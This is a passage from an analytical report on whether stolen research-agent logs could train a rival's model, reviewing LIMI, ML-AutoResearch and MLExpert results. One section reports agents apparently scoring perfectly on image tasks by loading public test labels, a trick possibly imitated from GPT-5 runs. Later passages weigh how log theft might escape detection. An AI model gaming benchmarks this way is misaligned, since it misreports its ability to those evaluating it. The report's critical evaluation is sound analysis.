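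These comparisons leave out the students' scores before training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reran the experiment with the original code and data and added them. Most students scored lower after training than before, so for those students the "better" teacher was only the one that lowered their scores less.

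Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks where training should help. From the 23 varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, they kept the 15 on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Training consistently helped on 10 of the 15, and small students learned better from short reasoning than from long on only two of those 10. The count of two is rough, because most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task. But the size limit in maths evidently doesn't apply to every kind of task.

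A student seems to gain most when it is well behind the teacher on a task but good enough to follow the teacher's work. None of the maths benchmarks passed the 30-point test, which may be why training on them did so much harm. Yu and colleagues got gains from easy maths problems, but nearly all their students were base models, while the students that Kajitsuka and colleagues retested had already been fine-tuned by their developer. A model may benefit only once from learning to reason at length. A rival's current model presumably reasons at length already, so it would have to learn something more specific about research from stolen logs.

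A serious rival would have a large enough model by the standards of these experiments. Nobody knows whether learning from research logs requires a similar minimum size, or whether that minimum is 7 billion weights or several hundred billion. Maths problems also don't require the student model to act in an environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a "knowing-doing gap" between what a model predicts and how it acts as an agent, so results from maths may only partly carry over to research agents.

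### LIMI's 78 demonstrations

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation on agents. It claims that 78 well-chosen runs can teach a model to work autonomously on software and research, and that the quality of the runs matters far more than their number. If that were true of laboratory research, a thief would need to steal very few runs.

Sixty of the 78 tasks came from the work of developers and researchers, and the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. Four doctoral students worked through them with GPT-5 as the agent, repeating each task until it succeeded. The runs averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest had 152,000. They total about 3.3 million tokens, so "78 samples" makes the dataset sound smaller than it is. The data also contain human guidance, as internal laboratory logs do.

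The main student was GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights that was already built for reasoning, coding and agent work. It is roughly 27 times as large as the biggest student in the ChatGPT experiments. GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long software and research tasks, rose from 45.1 to 73.5. GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model with 106 billion weights, rose from 17.0 to 34.3, still below GLM-4.5's starting score.

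AgencyBench is not an independent test, because all fifteen people credited with the benchmark are also among *LIMI*'s 21 authors. The paper's example of a demonstration task, building the board game Gomoku, also matches one of the ten test tasks. The training questions drew on the group's own papers, including one about how well models track people's changing mental states and one about finding datasets, and two of the test tasks cover the same topics. Xiao and colleagues don't report a check for overlap, so the student may have trained on tasks very similar to several test tasks, or even on the Gomoku task itself.

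The gains were much smaller on seven benchmarks developed elsewhere, which cover customer service, programming, data science and scientific computing. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores in the paper. SII CLI is the harness in which the group recorded its training runs.

| Test | GLM-4.5 | After the 78 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench | 45.1 | 73.5 |
| Seven outside benchmarks, inside SII CLI | 42.1 | 45.6 |
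| The same seven, without SII CLI | 48.7 | 49.7 |

Xiao and colleagues report a bigger rise inside the harness, from 43.0 for the untrained model to 57.2 for the student, but those averages include the AgencyBench results. The 57.2 also doesn't match the published scores. The calculation that reproduces the untrained model's 43.0 from those scores gives 54.0 for the student.

Both models scored lower on the outside benchmarks inside the harness than without it, but training narrowed the gap from 6.5 points to about 4. The student probably learned, in part, how to work in SII CLI. It learned little about scientific computing. On SciCode, a benchmark of research programming problems, it solved 3.1 per cent of whole problems, up from 1.5, and 25.3 per cent of their parts, the same as before.

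The claim about quantity is based on a comparison with another group's data. GLM-4.5 reached only 47.8 on AgencyBench after training on that group's 10,000 coding examples, but those examples differed from the 78 runs in their tasks and how they were made, as well as in number. A fair test would compare 78 runs with 780 from the same source. Xiao and colleagues had several thousand more GitHub-based tasks, but they report no such comparison.

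No independent replication of *LIMI* seems to have appeared. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to software-engineering agents and also reports that carefully chosen runs can draw out an agent's abilities, provided the base model already understands code and can use tools. *LIMI*'s AgencyBench scores aren't comparable with those from a newer test also called *AgencyBench* (2026), on which GPT-5.2 passes only 28.1 per cent of tasks at the first attempt.

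*LIMI* is therefore good evidence that a few million tokens of demonstrations can greatly improve a strong model on a familiar kind of agent task, but only weak evidence that the improvement extends to research in general.

### Three conditions for copying a skill

Imitation seems to need a capable base model, data that include the reasoning, and coverage of the task.

Large AI developers probably meet the first condition. One way to check is to give the rival's model the tasks from the stolen logs before it is trained on those logs, and see whether it ever succeeds in, say, sixteen attempts. If it never does, the ChatGPT experiments suggest that the logs would mostly teach it to sound like a researcher. A small company that fine-tunes a cheap model would be much more likely to get this result.

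Stolen logs would meet the second condition better than anything a customer can buy. The student trained only on correct final solutions scored 7 points lower than before training. That result doesn't show how much a summary of the reasoning would help. *LIMI* suggests that agent data can be useful without the exact trace, since OpenAI doesn't give customers GPT-5's raw reasoning and the group presumably recorded only what the model showed them.

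Coverage is harder to judge. Yu and colleagues found that training on 500 maths problems with many solutions each improved models as much as training on 16,000 problems with a few each, so a thief may not need logs from every project. But all 500 problems were in the subject the models were learning. The stolen logs would likewise have to contain many examples of each activity the rival wants to copy. OpenAI's logs probably contain many examples of running experiments but not of choosing them, so even a thief who took everything would only partly meet the coverage condition.

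None of these experiments tested whether a student could improve machine-learning models, the skill a rival laboratory would want most. Cai and colleagues tested this in *ML-AutoResearch*, using small students and recorded GPT-5 runs.

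## ML-AutoResearch: small models trained on GPT-5's research runs

Cai and colleagues ran the closest public test of whether research runs from one developer's model can train another developer's model. They trained three of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, on runs by OpenAI's GPT-5. The experiment differs from a theft in two ways. OpenAI's customers can't see GPT-5's raw reasoning, so the Qwen3 models presumably imitated only the short discussion of its plan that the harness prompted GPT-5 to write before each command. Cai and colleagues also had a working environment for every run, because they generated the tasks themselves.

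### From 1,000 topics to 17,000 runs

GPT-5 both wrote the tasks and attempted them. For each of 1,000 machine-learning topics, it proposed a task and a metric. If the task needed data, it searched for a dataset on Hugging Face, a website that hosts public datasets and models. It then wrote a task description, starter code with a deliberately simple baseline, and a scoring script. A program ran the code and sent any errors back to GPT-5 to fix. This process produced 555 working tasks without human supervision.

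One task is to build a system that answers questions by combining facts from several paragraphs. The baseline answers "yes" to any question that starts with a word such as "is" or "did", and to any other question with the title of the first paragraph. It scores 0.022 out of 1, so almost any properly trained system would beat it.

GPT-5 made about 34,000 attempts at the 555 tasks, roughly 60 per task. About 35 per cent of the runs exceeded the limit of 32,768 tokens. Cai and colleagues dropped those, along with runs that failed to beat the baseline, and kept 17,000. If they applied the length limit first, about three-quarters of the remaining runs beat the baseline. That rate depends as much on how strong the baselines were as on GPT-5's ability.

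They then trained the students on the 17,000 runs with SFT. This was a small job by a large laboratory's standards. The 4B and 8B students trained for at most 1,500 steps of 64 runs each, or about six passes through the data at most.

### How MLGym scores an agent

The main test was MLGym (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 13 tasks for research agents. The tasks include classifying images, training a small language model, predicting house prices and writing a strategy for a repeated game. The agent gets starter code for each task and up to 50 steps to improve on it.

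Nathani and colleagues place MLGym at Level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 means improving on a baseline that is not the best known method, while a new scientific contribution is Level 3. The agent can also check its score on the test set any number of times, so it rarely has to judge whether an improvement is real, which is one of the hardest parts of laboratory research.

The 13 tasks use different units, so MLGym combines them into one number, the area under the performance profile (AUP). For tasks where a higher score is better, the calculation is:

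r = best score of any model on the task ÷ this model's score

ρ(τ) = share of tasks on which log₁₀ r ≤ τ

AUP = area under the curve ρ(τ), up to the τ at which every model's curve has reached 1

Suppose there are two tasks, and an agent has the best score on one and half the best score on the other. The logarithm of 2 is 0.30, so the curve stays at 0.5 until τ = 0.30 and then rises to 1. If the weakest model's curve reaches 1 at τ = 1, the agent's AUP is 0.5 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.70 = 0.85. An agent with the best score on both tasks would get 1. (The example measures the area from τ = 0. The published formula starts at τ = 1, which would ignore any shortfall of less than tenfold.)

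AUP depends on which other models are in the comparison, since they determine both the best score and the end of the curve, so a 9 per cent gain in AUP doesn't mean that an agent's results were 9 per cent better. The penalty for failure is also small. An agent that produces no valid solution, or does worse than the baseline, gets a ratio only 5 per cent worse than the baseline's own. A student can therefore go from failing a task every time to completing it every time and gain very little AUP.

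### How firm the gains are

Cai and colleagues tested each model three times with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. They later retrained the 8B and 14B students from scratch with three training seeds and tested each copy three times. The second benchmark in the table, MLAgentBench, comes from the 2023 paper of the same name by Huang, Vora and colleagues.

| Student | AUP gain, main test | AUP gain, retrained copies | MLAgentBench before | MLAgentBench after |
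|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 5.7% | Not tested | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 8B | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| 14B | 5.9% | 4.0% | 0.126 | 0.420 |

AUP varied far more between seeds than between trained and untrained models. In one comparison, the untrained 8B model scored 1.58, 0.63 and 0.85 on the three seeds. The models' scores mostly rose and fell together, probably because one very bad result from any model lengthens the curve for all of them. Comparing the trained and untrained models on the same seed therefore removes much of this variation.

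The retrained copies are better for judging whether the gains are due to chance, because they show whether training again would produce the same gain. The 8B model's mean AUP rose from 0.871 to 0.910 and the 14B model's from 0.904 to 0.940. Judging by the spread that Cai and colleagues report, each gain is about 1.5 times its standard error (the typical error in such an estimate), while scientists usually look for at least two. The gains are probably real, since both models improved, but the true gains could easily be half or twice as large.

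The reported gains have also shrunk as the testing improved. In March 2026 an earlier version of the work, Cai and Behl's *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, reported AUP gains of 9 per cent for the 4B student and 12 per cent for the 8B student. The later paper reports 5.7 and 9.1 per cent. In the most careful test, on the retrained copies, the 8B gain falls to 4.4 per cent, little more than a third of the 12 per cent first reported.

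More data seemed to help. Cai and colleagues added runs from GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, and trained another 14B student on the mixture. Its AUP was 7.0 per cent above the untrained model's, compared with 1.8 per cent for the original student under the same conditions. This comparison used the best runs from a single seed, and the mixture changed the teacher as well as the amount of data.

The MLAgentBench results are more convincing. Across three model sizes and three seeds, the student beat its untrained version in seven of nine comparisons, and both scored zero in the other two. The size of the gain is still uncertain, since the 14B student's scores ranged from 0.207 to 0.584. Cai and colleagues also give scores for only five of the benchmark's 13 tasks. Three of the five are what Huang and colleagues call canonical tasks, which use well-studied datasets, and none is among the recent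 Kaggle contests that Huang and colleagues' own agents did poorly on.

### Perfect scores on image tasks

Some of the MLGym scores are implausibly high. On CIFAR-10, a standard test in which a model sorts small photographs into ten classes, the 8B and 14B students each averaged 0.667 over three runs, including one invalid run counted as zero. Each student's other two runs must therefore have scored 1.0, or 100 per cent accuracy. Even the best published image classifiers make some mistakes on CIFAR-10, and these students had only 50 steps and limited training time.

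The 14B student's average on image captioning implies the same thing. That task uses BLEU, which measures how closely a caption matches one written by a person. The untrained 14B model scored about 0.30, and the student averaged 0.760. The reported spread is only possible if two of the student's three runs scored 1.0, which requires reproducing the human captions word for word. On Fashion MNIST, which uses pictures of clothes, the student's average of 0.977 also fits two perfect runs.

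The most likely explanation is that the agents found the test answers. MLGym lets an agent read the scoring script but not change it, and public copies of CIFAR-10 include the test labels. An agent could load the labels and submit them as its predictions. A scoring error might also produce perfect scores. On MLAgentBench, which leaves test labels out of the agent's files, the 14B student's normalised CIFAR-10 score was a believable 0.867, with almost no variation between runs.

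The students may have learned the trick from GPT-5. If GPT-5 ever copied the answers in a training task, the run would have beaten its baseline and passed the filter. No untrained Qwen3 model had perfect scores on these tasks, and neither did the students that Cai and colleagues later trained on another teacher's runs. This only suggests that the trick came from GPT-5, because a more capable student might also discover it on its own. A thief who sorts stolen logs by score would face the same risk, since the highest-scoring runs would include any in which the agent cheated.

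### Finishing the task

The three image tasks make AUP harder to trust, so the table uses a simpler measure, the number of valid runs, in which the model produced a solution that the scorer accepted. It covers nine other MLGym tasks, with three runs of each. It also omits a logic puzzle for which the untrained 4B model has no published result.

| Model size | Valid runs before training | Valid runs after training |
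|---|---|---|
| 4B | 16 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| 8B | 15 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| 14B | 22 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

Training had a large and consistent effect on how often the models got a working result, but AUP barely reflects it because the metric penalizes failure so lightly. The untrained 4B and 8B models almost never got a working result on the three tasks that involve reinforcement learning, and after training both did every time.

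The quality of the solutions improved much less. The untrained 14B model and its student both completed all three runs on seven tasks, not counting image captioning. The student did better on four and worse on three. It improved a lot at driving a simulated car up a hill (from 29 to 51) and at one of the games, while its other two gains were tiny. It got worse at the arcade game Breakout (from 48 to 40) and wrote slower code for the logic puzzle.

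Some of the valid runs may contain hardly any research. The 4B student scored exactly 0.880 on house prices in all three runs, as did an 8B student with a different teacher and a 3B student from an older model family. These identical scores suggest that the students submitted the starter code's model nearly unchanged. The untrained 4B model failed once on this task, but its two valid runs averaged about 0.894, so training made the model more reliable here but slightly lowered its score on valid runs.

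Cai and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by cause. The untrained models mostly failed in editing loops, in which an agent makes one useless change to the code after another until it runs out of steps. The students could usually get out of these loops and try something else. Their most common failure was submitting in the wrong format. Crashes that an agent couldn't fix were a small share of the failures, and were even rarer in the 14B student.

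To escape a loop, an agent must notice that its last few changes did nothing, and the teacher's runs contain many examples of what to do next. This looks like a real gain in carrying out research. Stronger commercial models mostly failed by scoring below the baseline, which Cai and colleagues attribute to a lack of "exploratory creativity" that their students overcame. That explanation is harder to accept, because an agent can fall far below the baseline by attempting an ambitious redesign but not by handing in the starter code.

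### Research skill or familiarity with the interface

One possible objection is that the students had only learned how to use MLGym. The training tasks used MLGym's format, and the students could have picked up its commands and submission rules from any of the 17,000 runs. *LIMI*'s student had a similar advantage in its own harness. Cai and colleagues accept that familiarity with the format may have contributed to the results.

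The change in failures doesn't settle the question. Submitting in the wrong format became the students' most common failure, which would be unexpected if they had mastered the interface. But they failed so rarely that they may still have made fewer format errors than before.

MLAgentBench is a better test because agents act differently in it than in MLGym. In MLGym, an agent writes a discussion and one shell command. Huang and colleagues designed MLAgentBench around named actions such as "Edit Script", and their own agent writes a reflection, a research plan and a fact check before choosing an action. Commands learned in MLGym are of little use there, so the students' gains on MLAgentBench suggest that they learned something more general, though possibly something as basic as working in small steps and checking the output after each one.

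Cai and colleagues also checked whether the training tasks resembled the test tasks. They looked for shared eight-word sequences and used a language model to turn each task description into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity was below 0.30. Only six of the 555 training tasks scored above 0.60 against any test task, and none scored above 0.70. Runs on those six made up less than 0.9 per cent of the training data.

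These checks compare the wording of tasks and would miss a dataset that appears in both training and test under different descriptions. This could easily have happened, because the prompt that told GPT-5 to invent tasks gave image classification on CIFAR-10 and sentiment analysis on IMDb film reviews as examples. CIFAR-10 is in both benchmarks and IMDb is in MLAgentBench, where the 14B student got its two highest normalised scores on these datasets (0.867 and 0.611). The student also improved on tasks that the prompt doesn't mention, including sorting papers in a citation network, where it scored 0.431. A check of the datasets would show how much of the gain came from practice on the same data.

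The third test, AutoResearch, resembles the invented run at the start of this report. The agent reads a script that trains a small language model and looks for better settings. The measure is bits per byte, the amount of information the trained model needs to predict each byte of new text, so lower is better. The students' first suggestion improved on the baselines by 5 per cent. This could come from having seen many sensible learning rates in GPT-5's runs, though Cai and colleagues call it "creative reasoning". The first suggestion also doesn't show how well the students respond to results, because they have none to respond to yet.

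### Which runs were worth keeping

Cai and colleagues trained one student only on runs that beat the baseline and another on unfiltered runs. The filtered student did better on nine of the 13 MLGym tasks. Its two biggest gains were on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it got perfect scores. The unfiltered student got 10 per cent on Fashion MNIST and had no valid result on CIFAR-10. Copied answers may again explain the perfect scores, so the success filter's true advantage may be smaller. The next biggest gain was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the filtered student was 82 per cent accurate and the unfiltered student 35 per cent. The unfiltered student was better at two of the three games, Breakout and the simulated car.

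The filter keeps or discards whole runs, so it doesn't remove failed experiments from runs that ended well. The invented run would pass with its collapse and diagnosis intact because it eventually beat the baseline. The students' training data therefore included plenty of mistakes, but only ones GPT-5 recovered from.

Cai and colleagues trained one 4B student only on complete runs that fit within the 32,768-token limit, and another on a larger set that included longer runs cut down to fit. The first student did better, despite training on fewer runs. A shortened run may stop before the agent has solved the problem, or before the result that explains its earlier choices.

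Doubling the limit to 64,000 tokens made no clear difference. The students trained under the two limits scored the same on seven tasks, and each did better on three of the other six. But laboratory logs are often much longer than either limit. Even *LIMI*'s average run was over the shorter limit, which would have excluded most of that collection's text. A thief who copied this method exactly would throw away the longest research projects, which are probably the hardest to reproduce by other means. Cutting long runs into overlapping pieces, as Du and colleagues do, avoids much of this loss.

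The base model mattered too. Cai and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller and older model. The number of tasks on which it produced valid solutions rose from six to seven out of 13, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10 per cent, no better than random guessing. A student that still fails on six tasks has not learned to do machine-learning research, although Cai and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. GPT-5's runs seem to have helped the Qwen3 students far more, which were better to begin with.

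### Replacing GPT-5 with an open model

Cai and colleagues also tested whether students learn as much from a public model's runs as from GPT-5's. If they did, there would be little reason to steal a secret model's runs. The test replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3-32B, an open model about twice the size of the largest student. Qwen3-32B attempted the same 555 tasks and produced 6,000 runs, of which 2,100 (35 per cent) passed the filters, compared with half of GPT-5's.

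Students trained on these runs gained 3.0 per cent in AUP at 8B and 3.2 per cent at 14B. The 14B student improved on all three seeds. The 8B result is much weaker, because the whole gain comes from one seed. The score hardly changed on another seed and fell from 0.633 to 0.552 on the third.

Measured by AUP, GPT-5 was not much better than Qwen3-32B as a teacher. Its retrained students gained 4.4 and 4.0 per cent, about a point more than Qwen3-32B's, and uncertainty in both experiments could account for the difference. GPT-5's advantage was much clearer in the number of valid runs. On the nine tasks in the table above, its students completed all 27 runs at both sizes, while Qwen3-32B's completed 17 at 8B and 24 at 14B.

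The amount of training data may explain part of this difference, since GPT-5 supplied eight times as many runs. Training a student on only 2,100 of GPT-5's runs would test this, but Cai and colleagues don't report doing so. GPT-5 also wrote and checked all the tasks, so even the students trained on Qwen3-32B's runs depended on it indirectly.

The experiment suggests that much of a research log's value can come from the tasks and scoring programs used to produce it. A developer with 555 working tasks and a scoring program for each can have any competent model attempt them, then train on the successful attempts. It could even use its own model as the teacher. A rival that can build such tasks and scoring programs has less need to steal logs of this kind of work.

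That substitute is less useful to a large rival than to someone training a 14B model. Many open models can outperform a 14B student, but a developer near the frontier would have few teachers better than its own model, and the stolen logs might come from one of them. The developer would also have no substitute for logs of research that no program can score.

Cai and colleagues say their method teaches execution and refinement rather than novelty, and the detailed results fit that description. Even the refinement seems to have been uneven, since the student models finished far more often but their finished work was only sometimes better. As a next step, Cai and colleagues propose reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

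## MLExpert: 636 recorded runs followed by practice

In October 2026, Du and colleagues at East China Normal University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained MLExpert to imitate recorded research runs, then had it practice through reinforcement learning. They tested it after each stage, so the results show how much it gained from imitation and how much from practice.

MLExpert started as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Alibaba model with 35 billion weights, about 3 billion of which are used per token. Its main teacher was GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, an open-weight model according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anyone can download an open-weight model and read all of its output, including its reasoning, so Du and colleagues could train the student on the teacher's raw reasoning. OpenAI hides GPT-5's raw reasoning, so in that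 respect MLExpert's training data are more like stolen lab logs than ML-AutoResearch's GPT-5 runs are.

### Medals after each stage

The main test was MLE-Bench Lite, the 22 least complex of the 75 past Kaggle contests that Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) adapted for AI agents in *MLE-bench*. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to each of the 22 in under two hours, excluding model training time. The tasks include recognising dog breeds in photographs, predicting New York taxi fares and detecting whale calls in recordings.

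An agent wins a medal if its final submission would have placed high enough on the contest's original leaderboard. A bronze requires finishing in the top 10 per cent of a contest with at least 1,000 teams, but only the top 40 per cent of one with fewer than 250. Chan and colleagues caution that agents can often use newer techniques than the original contestants had. Unlike in MLGym, the agent never sees its score on the hidden test data, so it must set aside some of its own data to judge which solution is best.

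At each stage, Du and colleagues tested the model three times on each of the 22 contests, so each rate in the table covers 66 attempts. The medal counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Stage | Medal rate | Standard error (points) | Medals in 66 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.9% | 5.5 | 25 |
| After SFT on general agent runs | 47.0% | 1.5 | 31 |
| After SFT on research runs | 62.1% | 1.5 | 41 |
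| After RL | 72.7% | 2.6 | 48 |

Training added 23 medals. Ten came with the research runs, seven with RL, and six with the first stage, which used ordinary coding and tool-use runs from StepFun, another Chinese AI company. A rival wouldn't need a laboratory's research logs for that first stage.

The gain from the research runs is about seven times its standard error, and the gain from RL is about three and a half times. The gain from the general runs is less certain, at 1.6 times. These standard errors are rough estimates because they come from three evaluations of a single trained copy on the same 22 contests. Training the model again might change the gains, as it did in ML-AutoResearch.

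The shares might also change if the stages came in a different order. RL applied directly to the base model might have added more than seven medals, or none. (A later section covers Faraday, a research agent that learned by RL without a teacher's research runs.)

MLExpert's gold medals rose from 15 to 33 out of 66 attempts, and the number of submissions that beat the median human contestant rose from 41 to 56, so its improvement doesn't depend on one threshold. Medal rates alone can mislead, because a tiny difference in score may decide whether a submission gets a medal. In the tests reported in *MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of machine-learning experiments, more than half of all gold medals came from one contest, and one method won twice as many golds as another but ranked lower on the leaderboards on average.

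OpenAI's *MLE-Bench*, the benchmark's public code page, lists known problems with five of the 22 contests. In three of the five, the top and median leaderboard scores hardly differ. In another, the task is to predict whether a request for free pizza will succeed, and one data field reveals the answer. Even if MLExpert had learned to exploit that field, this contest could account for at most three of the 23 extra medals.

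### The teacher's own score

Du and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 but not its predecessor GLM-5.2, which was the teacher. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes another research agent trained from the same Qwen model, reports scores for GLM-5.2. It won medals in 59.1 per cent of attempts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and in 62.1 and 66.7 per cent with two versions of a harness designed for this kind of contest.

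After SFT on the research runs, the student's medal rate was 62.1 per cent. Copying therefore seems to have brought the student roughly level with its teacher, and practice improved it further. The comparison is rough because the *Frontis-MA1* tests used a much weaker chip. But GPT-5.5's medal rate was the same in both groups' tests with OpenAI's Codex harness, and so was MiniMax M3's, so the hardware may not have mattered much.

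A student can match its teacher's average by imitation because that average includes the teacher's failures, while the trainer can select mostly successful runs for the student to imitate, as happened here. It is unclear whether this would work with a much stronger teacher. The base model already won medals in more than a third of attempts, so it was probably good enough to follow GLM-5.2's work. The best laboratory agents might be further ahead of a rival's model than GLM-5.2 was of this one.

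MLExpert's final score of 72.7 per cent equals those of GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5 in the same harness. But each of those models was evaluated only once, and only MLExpert had trained in the harness. With Claude Code as the harness, GLM-5.3 scored 77.3 per cent and MLExpert scored 69.7 per cent.

The Claude Code results are also some evidence against the objection that a student learns little beyond its harness. With Claude Code, the base model won 28 medals and MLExpert won 46. That gain of 18 is nearly four-fifths of the gain in MLExpert's own harness. By comparison, *LIMI*'s 78 demonstrations produced only small gains outside the tests its own group built. But Du and colleagues report Claude Code scores only for the base model and the finished student, so we can't tell whether the skill that carried over came from copying or from practice.

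### What was in the 636 runs

Of the 636 recorded runs, 412 were attempts at machine-learning contests. The other 224 were scientific experiments, on tasks that Du and colleagues built from papers in Nature-family journals. GLM-5.2 produced all the contest runs and 143 of the scientific ones, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max produced the other 81.

The contest runs covered 236 tasks, so the student trained on fewer than two runs per task on average. ML-AutoResearch's students trained on about 30 per task, but those runs were short. MLExpert's training sequences could be up to 262,144 tokens long, eight times ML-AutoResearch's limit, so its student could learn from much longer stretches of work.

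A third of the training examples came from a helper agent, which the main agent could ask to explore the data or diagnose a result. The helper worked in a separate context and returned a summary. Du and colleagues used 1,843 records of this work as separate examples, which gave extra weight to interpreting results.

When Du and colleagues cut off the worsening end of a contest run, they kept a random number of tool interactions, up to ten, after the best submission and stopped before the next submission. The random length may prevent the student from learning that work always stops right after a good result.

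Cutting off the ends of runs can also remove useful material. Suppose a run's submissions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. The first is the earliest best score, and the two after it average 0.45, which is 25 per cent lower and past the 5 per cent limit. The trainer would cut the run soon after the first submission, so the student would not be trained on the teacher's recovery.

### What a thief would save

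After processing, the training data came to about 302 million tokens, or 1.2 gigabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. The original logs were smaller, because Du and colleagues included some examples twice and repeated earlier history in later examples. The student's weights, at two bytes each, would take up 70 gigabytes. A company that watches for large data transfers might therefore catch the theft of weights but miss the theft of logs like these.

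The training cost can be estimated with a common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token. Du and colleagues passed over the data eight times:

6 × 3 billion weights × 302 million tokens × 8 passes ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at best. At 40 per cent of that speed, the training would take one chip about 30 hours. This estimate leaves out long-context attention, the work of relating each token to all those before it. That work grows quickly with sequence length and could multiply the total computation several times at the average length here, 258,000 tokens.

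The experiments in the logs used far more compute than the training. If the teacher's runs had the same 12-hour limit as the tests, the 412 contest runs took up to 4,944 hours on an H200, more than 160 times the estimate for training. Even if attention made training take ten times as long, the experiments could still have taken 16 times as long as the training. The 4,944 hours exclude the scientific runs, the runs that failed the filter and the compute used to run the teacher.

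A thief would therefore avoid paying for the experiments but would still have to pay for the training. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the contest experiments cost at most about $15,000 and the training about $90, so the saving hardly matters at this scale. A laboratory's experiments may each occupy hundreds of chips for days, yet leave a log no longer than one from a Kaggle contest. Because the cost of training on a log depends on its length, a thief would save more by stealing logs of more expensive experiments.

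### Why copying drifts

A student that copies well at each step can still go wrong over a long run, and MLExpert had up to 3,000 steps per contest. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of doing something the teacher wouldn't have done. Its chance of following the teacher's path for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and for 1,000 steps it is less than one in 20,000.

Leaving the path matters because the student may face situations that the teacher's runs don't contain. In the invented run, the student might triple the learning rate as the teacher did, but also introduce a bug in the data loading. The run would collapse for both reasons. The logs include an example of diagnosing a learning rate that rose too fast, so the student might lengthen the warm-up, see no improvement and have no example of what to do next.

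Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage such errors can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

J is the expected total penalty for a run, T is the number of steps, and ε is the student's error rate, the chance that it chooses a different action from the teacher. The bound assumes each step's penalty is between 0 and 1, and it measures ε only in situations the teacher reaches. T is squared because the student can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can raise the penalty at every later step.

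With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a run of 100 steps has an extra cost of at most 10. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the bound to 40. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the bound for 100 steps is 100, which is the highest cost the run could have, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Ross and colleagues note that in some problems a copy's performance does worsen with the square of the task's length. The effect is probably weaker in research, partly because the formula counts any departure from the teacher as an error, even an equally good experiment. MLExpert's harness also stores every earlier solution, so the agent can return to one that worked, and the agent always keeps its best candidate ready to submit. A bad idea at step 500 may therefore waste some hours without ruining the result.

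Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound for a student that has a low error rate in the situations it gets into itself:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

Here, u is the most one mistake could add to the cost if the teacher took over right after it. If the teacher could recover within a few steps, u is small, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

To achieve this, Ross and colleagues let the student act, ask the teacher what it would have done in each situation, and add the answers to the training data. A thief can't do this with logs alone, because they contain the teacher's choices only in situations the teacher met. The thief could put the student's situations to the laboratory's public model, but the laboratory might notice the prompts. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, this method does no better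 than plain copying, even when the teacher answers every question.

A rival could also create examples of recovery with models it already has. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), from the same Shanghai laboratory, describes a method for web research. While one model searches, a supervisor model looks for repeated searches, lack of progress and important conclusions that need checking. The supervisor then reviews the evidence and suggests a new direction. Afterwards, the trainers delete the supervisor's prompts and put its reviews into the first model's reasoning, so that a student model trained on the result learns to correct itself.

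### Practice on the student's own runs

Reinforcement learning deals with drift more directly, because the student practises in situations its own choices created. If the student introduces a bug, it has to find the bug to score well, and training then makes it more likely to repeat the steps that worked.

It is hard to tell which steps in a long run deserve credit, so Du and colleagues split each run into windows. A window covers everything the model did between one experiment's result and the next, and every step in it gets the same reward. In the invented run, the first window contains the decision to triple the learning rate and ends with the collapse. The second contains the diagnosis and the longer warm-up and ends with the loss of 3.11. If the first experiment crashed and the second scored well enough for a bronze medal, the rewards would be −1.0 and 1.0. A single reward for the whole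 run would have encouraged tripling the learning rate as well as the steps that fixed the problem.

Windows have a drawback for research. A reward of −1.0 for tripling the learning rate trains the student to avoid reasonable guesses that turn out badly. Over time, the student might stop trying risky ideas, including some that would have worked.

The rewards also depend heavily on the contest. A valid submission that falls short of a medal gets −0.4, or −0.2 if it improves on the previous one, so training discourages the steps that led to it even when they helped. In an easy contest, a submission that scores worse than the previous one but still earns a silver medal gets 0.8, so training encourages the steps that led to it. Du and colleagues use these rewards without comparing them with what the model usually achieves on the same contest. The method still worked, but the student probably received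 many misleading signals.

Du and colleagues illustrate the effect of practice with a contest on identifying birds from sound recordings. The score is the chance that a program ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The student trained only by copying started at 0.60 and reached 0.88. After RL, the student started at 0.58 and reached 0.964. It began with simple audio features, switched to a network already trained on sound, then retrained a stronger network and averaged several saved versions of it.

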